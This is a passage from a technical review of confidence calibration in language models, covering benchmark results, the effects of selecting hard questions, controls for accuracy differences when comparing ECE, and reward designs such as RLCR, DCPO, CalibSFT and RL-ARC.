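| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.962 | 0.910 | −0.052 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 0.944 | 0.820 | −0.124 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 0.820 | 0.924 | +0.105 |
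| LSAT-AR (law-school logic) | 0.586 | 0.840 | +0.255 |
| LifeEval | 0.534 | 0.606 | +0.072 |
| HaluEval (judging given answers) | 0.521 | 0.689 | +0.168 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four, consistent with the hard-easy effect. Within each group, however, overconfidence didn't rise steadily as accuracy fell. The models were more underconfident on reading comprehension than on science, although they got slightly fewer reading questions right. They were also much more overconfident on law-school logic than on LifeEval, where they were less accurate.

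The prompts also differed between benchmarks. On SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, the model had to give a probability for every option, while on BoolQ it had to give only its confidence in its answer. Dividing 100% among several options may lead a model to give more weight to the alternatives, so the difference in prompts could explain part of the change from underconfidence on SAT-EN to overconfidence on BoolQ.

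LSAT-AR also shows that the same questions can be hard for one model and easy for another. Four models got more than 95% right and were underconfident by 2 points on average. On average, the other seven got 37% right and were overconfident by 41 points. This comparison holds the subject and format constant, but it involves different models and only 86 questions.

On HaluEval, the models judged ready-made answers, of which 52.1% were true, so every model had the same "accuracy" and the same highest possible PCE, 0.479. The differences in their scores therefore came entirely from the confidence they stated. ECE ranged from 0.02 for o3 to 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4, which had a mean confidence of 96%.

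Chhikara tested nine models on three question sets. When the models had to produce the answer themselves, all nine had their highest ECE on SimpleQA, the hardest set, and their lowest on TriviaQA, the easiest. For GPT-4o, ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.315 to 0.071 as accuracy rose from 35% to 56% to 90%. The results for GPT-4o mini also allow a comparison of formats at equal accuracy. It got 47% right both on free-answer questions from FaVIQ, the middle set, and on SimpleQA questions with four options, but its ECE was 0.426 on the first and 0.320 on the second. Difficulty, measured by accuracy, can't explain that difference, although the subject matter of the two sets may explain part of it.

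In the same study, GPT-4o's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 90% to 96% with four options, but its ECE also rose, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the options made the model too confident. However, PCE cannot exceed the error rate, which was 0.045, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.045 of the ECE. At least 0.038 must come from underconfidence, so the model's confidence may have risen less than its accuracy.

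Models are underconfident on some very hard questions. One of the four question types in ConfidenceBench is about facts that a model has no way to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A human volunteer with internet access got 28% of these right, barely above chance. These questions are obviously hard, and the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence, the value that the prompt recommends for a random guess, but they were right considerably more often. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, was slightly underconfident here. There are only 50 questions of this type, so the size of the underconfidence is uncertain.

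The rule for counting an answer as right can also change the apparent difficulty. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave models 53 faulty proofs in one of their proof-checking tasks. GPT-5.2 recognized 91% of them as faulty but also located the error in only 64%. Its highest possible PCE is therefore 0.09 if recognizing a proof as faulty is enough, and 0.36 if the model must also locate the error. If it had stated a confidence of 0.95 for every faulty proof, its PCE would have been 0.04 under the first rule and 0.31 under the second. The evaluator has to tell the model which rule its confidence should refer to.

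### Selection of hard questions

Many benchmark designers test questions on existing models and remove those the models answer correctly. This can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 0.8 on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A designer keeps only the 200 questions that a second model got wrong. If the two models tend to fail on the same questions, the first model may get only 100 of the 200 right. Its PCE is 0.30 on the new benchmark, although it was 0 on the full set. On the 800 discarded questions, the model was underconfident, with an accuracy of 0.875.

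The size of this effect depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If their errors were unrelated, the first model would still get 80% of the remaining questions right, and selection would have no effect on average. Models from the same family often learn from similar data, so their errors are likely to overlap.

MSQA may have this problem. Chen and colleagues encouraged question writers to try their questions on commercial models first. They then ran each question five times on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and reviewers could revise, replace or reclassify questions that these models answered correctly more than three times. The models with published ECEs include later ones from all three families. Chen and colleagues also sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty. Representative models scored 54.7% on the easy and medium levels together and 38.9% on the hard level. The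 results don't include ECE by level, so they don't show how much of the overconfidence comes from the harder questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* also screened its questions against leading models and kept those that the models got wrong. A comparison with GSM8k therefore mixes the effects of difficulty and selection. A benchmark designer could measure the selection effect by keeping a random sample of the discarded questions and testing new models on those too.

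Selection of this kind can't explain the results on contest mathematics or LifeEval, because the organizers of the AIME write its problems for students and LifeEval varies the margin without regard to any model's answers. LifeEval is the cleanest evidence for the hard-easy effect in language models, because it also keeps the subject and format the same. The mathematics results cover a wider range of accuracy within one subject, but they come from one model whose training had led it to assign nearly full confidence to most of its answers.

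## Comparing models and training methods that differ in accuracy

A more accurate model can have a lower ECE than a less accurate one even if both assign confidence in the same way. For example, if two models always assign 100% confidence to their answers, one that gets 90% right has an ECE of 0.1, and one that gets 60% right has an ECE of 0.4.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend this to models whose confidence varies. Suppose two models have the same spread of confidence on their right answers, with mean μ<sub>1</sub>, and the same spread on their wrong answers, with mean μ<sub>0</sub>. They differ only in accuracy, a. If they are overconfident in every bin, each has

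$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1-\mu_1+\mu_0).$$

If two models both have a mean confidence of 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, the ECE is 0.31 for the model with an accuracy of 0.6 and 0.04 for the model with an accuracy of 0.9.

The formula also limits how much of an ECE difference accuracy can explain. If accuracy differs by d, ECE differs by d times (1 − μ<sub>1</sub> + μ<sub>0</sub>). This is at most d as long as the models are, on average, at least as confident in their right answers as in their wrong ones. Underconfident bins can only make the difference smaller, because their gaps grow with accuracy while the overconfident gaps shrink. So if one model's ECE is 0.20 lower and its accuracy is 0.05 higher, accuracy alone explains at most 0.05 of the 0.20. Readers can apply this check to any paper that reports both numbers, but it is only approximate for averages over several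 benchmarks, because the factor in brackets varies between benchmarks.

### How accuracy and ECE move together

Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of open models. Three pairs contrast a small model with a large one: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The other five contrast more and less reasoning by the same model: three sizes of Qwen3 with the thinking mode on and off, and two sizes of GPT-OSS at high and low effort.

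The questions came from five datasets: FreshQA and TriviaQA, which test factual knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro, which test reasoning. The number of questions ranged from 198 for GPQA Diamond to 2,841 for MMLU-Pro. The researchers obtained confidence in three ways: stated percentages, P(True), and agreement among ten answers.

Across the 40 combinations of pair and dataset, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). The further ahead a model was in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's. The formula predicts this, but it would also happen if more accurate models were better at assigning confidence. The interval is probably too narrow, because it matches the standard formula for 40 independent points, and these points share models and questions.

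### Three ways to control for accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose three controls to separate the two explanations. To see how each control works, suppose the two models that always claim 100% confidence answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 90 right and Model B gets 60 right, all of which A also gets right.

**Shared outcomes.** The evaluator keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Here that leaves 60 questions both got right and 10 both got wrong, so each model has an accuracy of 60/70, or 0.857, and an ECE of 0.143. Yang and colleagues call this instance-aligned calibration.

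**Reweighting.** The evaluator keeps all the answers but changes how much each one counts, so that the more accurate model's weighted accuracy equals the other's. They call this distribution-aligned calibration. The weights on A's answers are

$$w = \begin{cases} a_B/a_A & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

In the example, each of A's right answers gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 and each wrong one a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. The 90 right answers then count as 60 and the 10 wrong ones as 40. A's weighted accuracy is 0.6 and its confidence is still 1, so its ECE rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the same as B's.

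In what Yang and colleagues call candidate-aligned calibration, each model gives its confidence in both models' answers to every question, so both are scored on the same pool of answers. If A and B never give the same wrong answer, the pool has 140 different answers, of which 90 are right. If both models give 100% confidence to every answer in the pool, each has an ECE of 0.357.

| Comparison | ECE of Model A | ECE of Model B |
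|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Shared outcomes | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Reweighting to B's accuracy | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Shared pool | 0.357 | 0.357 |

### How often the ranking reverses

A control reverses a ranking if the model with the lower ECE without the control has the higher ECE with it. With three ways of obtaining confidence, there were 120 rankings to test. At least one control reversed the ranking in 86 of them (72%).

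That figure overstates the problem, because each ranking had three chances to reverse and a small difference can change sign by luck. The published rates imply that reweighting reversed 51 of the 120 rankings, shared outcomes 46 and the shared pool 43. Reweighting and shared outcomes both reversed the same 36 rankings. Yang and colleagues also resampled the questions 2,000 times to get 95% confidence intervals. Thirty-one rankings (26%) reversed clearly, meaning that the intervals with and without at least one of the controls lay entirely on opposite sides of 0.

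Reversals were much less common when the two accuracies differed by less than 0.1. Above 0.1, the rate did not keep rising as the difference grew.

The TriviaQA results for stated confidence include several different outcomes. Each cell gives the ECE of the less accurate model first:

| Pair | Accuracy | No control | Shared outcomes | Reweighting | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.414, 0.717 | 0.328, 0.206 | 0.270, 0.276 | 0.328, 0.400 | 0.284, 0.186 |
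| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.599, 0.791 | 0.299, 0.189 | 0.183, 0.183 | 0.299, 0.295 | 0.236, 0.188 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking off and on | 0.541, 0.645 | 0.251, 0.289 | 0.217, 0.317 | 0.251, 0.377 | 0.277, 0.264 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model has a much lower ECE than the smaller one, but its ECE is higher after reweighting and practically equal on shared outcomes. The larger Llama model's advantage disappears under both controls. Both larger models still have a lower ECE than the smaller ones in the shared pool, so they were better at judging the same answers. Qwen3 32B has a higher ECE with thinking on, despite better accuracy, and the controls on its own answers widen that difference.

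The controlled scores for the two sizes of GPT-OSS appear to contain a mistake. On TriviaQA and FreshQA, they are identical to the scores from the comparisons of high and low effort, even though those comparisons require different weights and a different set of questions. On TriviaQA, for example, the 20-billion-parameter model should keep its ECE of 0.250 when the larger model is reweighted to match it, but the published value is 0.311, which is its ECE when reweighted to match the accuracy of its own low-effort version. If the same mistake affects all five datasets and the counts of reversals include the affected scores, 15 of the 120 rankings lack a proper control.

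### What the controls discard

Comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong kept a median of 78% of the questions, and 55% in the worst case. The questions that both got wrong are useful for studying overconfidence because they show directly which model was more confident in its errors.

Reweighting discards the true frequency of errors. It also loses precision when a few answers carry much of the weight. In the example, 10 wrong answers carry 40% of it, so A's 100 answers are only as informative as about 50 equally weighted ones. The median loss in the real comparisons was 10%, and the largest was 86%. Reweighting also assumes that a change in a model's accuracy would not change its confidence on the answers it gets right or on those it gets wrong. A model that becomes less confident on harder questions would violate this assumption.

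More seriously, both controls can penalize a calibrated model. Suppose that Model A always states 0.9 and gets 90 of the 100 questions right, while Model B always states 0.6 and gets 60 right. Both have an ECE of 0. If the evaluator reweights A's answers to match B's accuracy, A's ECE rises to 0.30 and B's stays at 0. Reweighting B's answers to match A's accuracy instead raises B's ECE to 0.30 and leaves A's at 0. On the 70 questions with shared outcomes, A's ECE is 0.043 and B's is 0.257. The results conflict because the controls select or weight answers by whether they are right, information that was unavailable to either model when it stated its confidence.

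A low reweighted ECE doesn't mean that a model is calibrated. Yang and colleagues recommend reweighted ECE as the default score for comparing models, but it is better used as a check on ordinary ECE.

Someone deciding how far to trust a model's answers needs the ordinary ECE, PCE and mean gap on the kind of questions they will ask. For TriviaQA questions, the larger Qwen2.5 model is the better choice because it is right far more often and its stated confidence is off by an average of 21 percentage points instead of 33. Shared outcomes and reweighting help a researcher tell whether the larger model assigns confidence better or simply makes fewer errors. The shared pool does not distinguish a model's own answers from those of others, so it suits users who want a model to check or choose between answers from several sources.

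AUROC doesn't need reweighting. It compares right answers with wrong ones, so changing their proportions leaves it the same.

### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages certainty

Comparisons of training methods have the same problem, since training usually changes accuracy as well as confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning, such as GRPO, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes guessing worthwhile. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, while declining to answer earns 0. A wrong answer also gets 0 whether the model states a confidence of 1% or 100%, so the model has no incentive to report its uncertainty honestly.

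This explains why training doesn't correct overconfidence, but not why overconfidence would grow. Ma and colleagues offer an explanation based on output probabilities. The expected reward is the total probability that the model gives to right outputs, so training pushes probability towards outputs that earned a reward. The model becomes nearly certain of them, and this near-certainty carries over to similar questions that it gets wrong. Any division of probability among several right outputs earns the same expected reward, so their claim that the best possible model would put all its probability on a single output is too strong. The argument also doesn't directly apply to confidence that a model states in words.

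Damani and colleagues tested the effect on stated confidence with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The table gives average results before and after ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Model and training | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE |
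|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.397 → 0.630 | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Six other sets | 0.533 → 0.539 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.561 → 0.729 | 0.39 → 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Five other sets | 0.478 → 0.525 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.556 → 0.666 | 0.42 → 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Six other sets | 0.514 → 0.472 | 0.34 → 0.48 |

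On questions like those used in training, ECE fell each time, but accuracy rose by more, so higher accuracy could account for the whole improvement. On other questions, ECE rose. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE rose even though its accuracy was slightly higher, and the drop in Qwen3-8B's accuracy explains at most 4 of the 14 points by which its ECE rose. The best evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning damages calibration therefore comes from questions unlike those used in training.

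After training on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored almost the same on that dataset as a model that always outputs 100% confidence would. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, equal to its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared error of the confidence:

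$$R = z - (c-z)^2.$$

Here z is the verdict and c is the stated confidence. A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.04 at 0.2.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't raise its expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, even though this avoids the penalty. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best confidence is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The proof requires a penalty with a suitable upper limit. With the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the reward of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

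The results for Qwen2.5-7B come close to holding accuracy constant:

| Test questions | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 0.630 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.621 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary | 0.729 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.727 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR has slightly lower accuracy in both cases, so higher accuracy cannot explain its lower ECE. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR also had a lower ECE on the six other datasets, at 0.21 compared with 0.46 for the other method. Its accuracy there was 0.562, compared with 0.539. An ECE of 0.21 is still high.

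Prompting accounts for little of the gain. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without that analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

They also trained a separate model to predict whether the ordinarily trained model's answers were right. Because the answers are the same, this comparison controls for accuracy completely. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.07. On mathematics, ECE was 0.10, the same as for RLCR, and AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. The drawback is having to train and run a second large model.

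### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward such as RLCR's sacrifices accuracy. When an overconfident model learns to give more correct answers, its confidence tends to rise, but better calibration requires lower confidence, so the two goals push the model's parameters in opposing directions. This doesn't contradict the proof for RLCR, which describes the best possible end point rather than the steps towards it.

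Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward only to the confidence the model states afterward. The confidence reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines the correctness of that answer with the fraction of correct answers across several attempts at the same question.

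This reward is weak because it uses an absolute distance, which isn't a strictly proper scoring rule. Ma and colleagues' proof that separate training gives calibrated confidence assumes such a rule, so it doesn't cover this reward. Suppose the model is right in 80% of its attempts and both parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.9 after a right answer and 0.4 after a wrong one. A model that can't tell which attempts are right gets the highest expected reward by always stating 0.9 confidence, which is overconfident.

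These are the average results for Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks and three code benchmarks. The mathematics AUROCs cover only MATH-500 and the two AIME sets.

| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, code | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.574 | 0.372 | 0.53 | 0.514 | 0.287 | 0.77 |
| RLCR | 0.565 | 0.139 | 0.74 | 0.482 | 0.186 | 0.84 |
| DCPO | 0.608 | 0.128 | 0.91 | 0.515 | 0.175 | 0.85 |

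DCPO clearly improves on GRPO in ECE. The two have the same accuracy on code, and on mathematics accuracy explains at most 0.034 of the 0.244 difference in ECE. RLCR also has a much lower ECE than GRPO, despite being less accurate. But DCPO's ECE is only 0.011 below RLCR's in both fields, and its accuracy is 0.043 and 0.033 higher, so accuracy alone could account for its lower ECE. Better reasons to prefer DCPO to RLCR are its accuracy and its AUROC on mathematics, although that AUROC is uncertain because the AIME sets are small.

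### CalibSFT

A reward can correct only the confidences that a model states during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the September 2026 paper that proposed an extra training stage, reports that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before reinforcement learning. Training pushes each value in proportion to how often the model states it, so a confidence that appears in one response in 1,000 gets a hundredth of the push of an equally good one that appears in one in ten.

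Confidence remained concentrated at high values under RLCR. Accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

The extra stage, CalibSFT, comes before reinforcement learning. The researchers had the model answer each training question 50 times, then replaced the confidence stated in each response with a target halfway between the response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the model's success rate on that question. For a question with a success rate of 0.6, the target is 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones, which averages to 0.6 across all the responses. They selected equal numbers of responses for each target value and trained the model to state these targets. They trained it on the reasoning only from right responses.

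They then ran several methods on Qwen3-8B, with and without the extra stage. The averages cover eight sets of mathematics problems and eight general sets:

| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, general | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.642 | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.439 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.653 | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.440 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.672 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.457 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
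| DCPO | 0.647 | 0.122 | 0.782 | 0.440 | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.648 | 0.104 | 0.851 | 0.448 | 0.173 | 0.728 |

The reductions in ECE from CalibSFT in the table are larger than the rise in accuracy can explain. For RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell by 0.059 while accuracy rose by 0.019. The paper also tested three other methods that reward calibrated confidence, making ten comparisons in all. Higher accuracy could account for the entire improvement in only one of them, the mathematics result for CoCA, where accuracy rose by about 0.014 and ECE fell by about the same amount. On the general questions, every improvement in ECE was at least twice the rise in accuracy.

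The same table includes a second test of DCPO, with less favorable results than the original. RLCR was slightly more accurate than ordinary training on mathematics, so it did not show the loss of accuracy that DCPO is meant to avoid. DCPO had a lower ECE than RLCR on mathematics but also a lower AUROC, and it was slightly worse on both measures on the general questions. The ranking of RLCR and DCPO is therefore unsettled, and because the two studies used different training setups and benchmarks, their disagreement doesn't show which result is more typical.

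### RL-ARC

Lee and Lee published another variation on RLCR in October 2026. Their method, RL-ARC, has the model state one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. The reward penalizes the squared difference between the two confidences after a right answer, and the squared confidence in the reasoning after a wrong one. The rest of the reward is the same as in RLCR.

Together these penalties favor some underconfidence. If both have the same weight λ, the answer confidence with the highest expected reward is

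$$c = \frac{p}{1+\lambda\,p\,(1-p)},$$

which is below the true probability p unless p is 0 or 1. With λ = 1 and p = 0.5, it is 0.4. The effect is small for small weights, but it would lower PCE even for a model that was already calibrated.

Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics. The last is a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Each cell gives RLCR first and RL-ARC second:

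| Model | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.548, 0.565 | 0.22, 0.18 | 0.58, 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Other | 0.460, 0.473 | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.660, 0.661 | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.76, 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other | 0.510, 0.516 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.66, 0.69 |
| Llama-8B | Mathematics | 0.521, 0.567 | 0.29, 0.25 | 0.80, 0.81 |
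| Llama-8B | Other | 0.421, 0.433 | 0.28, 0.19 | 0.64, 0.64 |

On the other questions, RL-ARC's ECE is lower by 0.04 to 0.09, while its accuracy is higher by no more than 0.013, which is too little to account for the gains in calibration. For the Llama model on mathematics, accuracy rose by 0.046 and ECE fell by 0.04, so the rise in accuracy could explain all of the improvement. The difference of 0.01 for Qwen3-8B on mathematics is too small to interpret, although AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.83.

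For Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty after wrong answers seems to account for most of the improvement in calibration. On the other questions, this penalty alone gave an ECE of 0.15, compared with 0.21 for the penalty after right answers alone and 0.20 for RLCR. The penalty after wrong answers doesn't by itself shift the optimal answer confidence away from p, so the built-in preference for underconfidence isn't needed to explain the improvement.

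None of the four papers on training used shared outcomes, reweighting or a shared pool as a control when comparing its methods, and Yang and colleagues tested models but did not compare training methods. The limit based on accuracy rules out the simplest alternative explanation for most of the gains. Applying the controls would require each method's confidence and verdict for every question.
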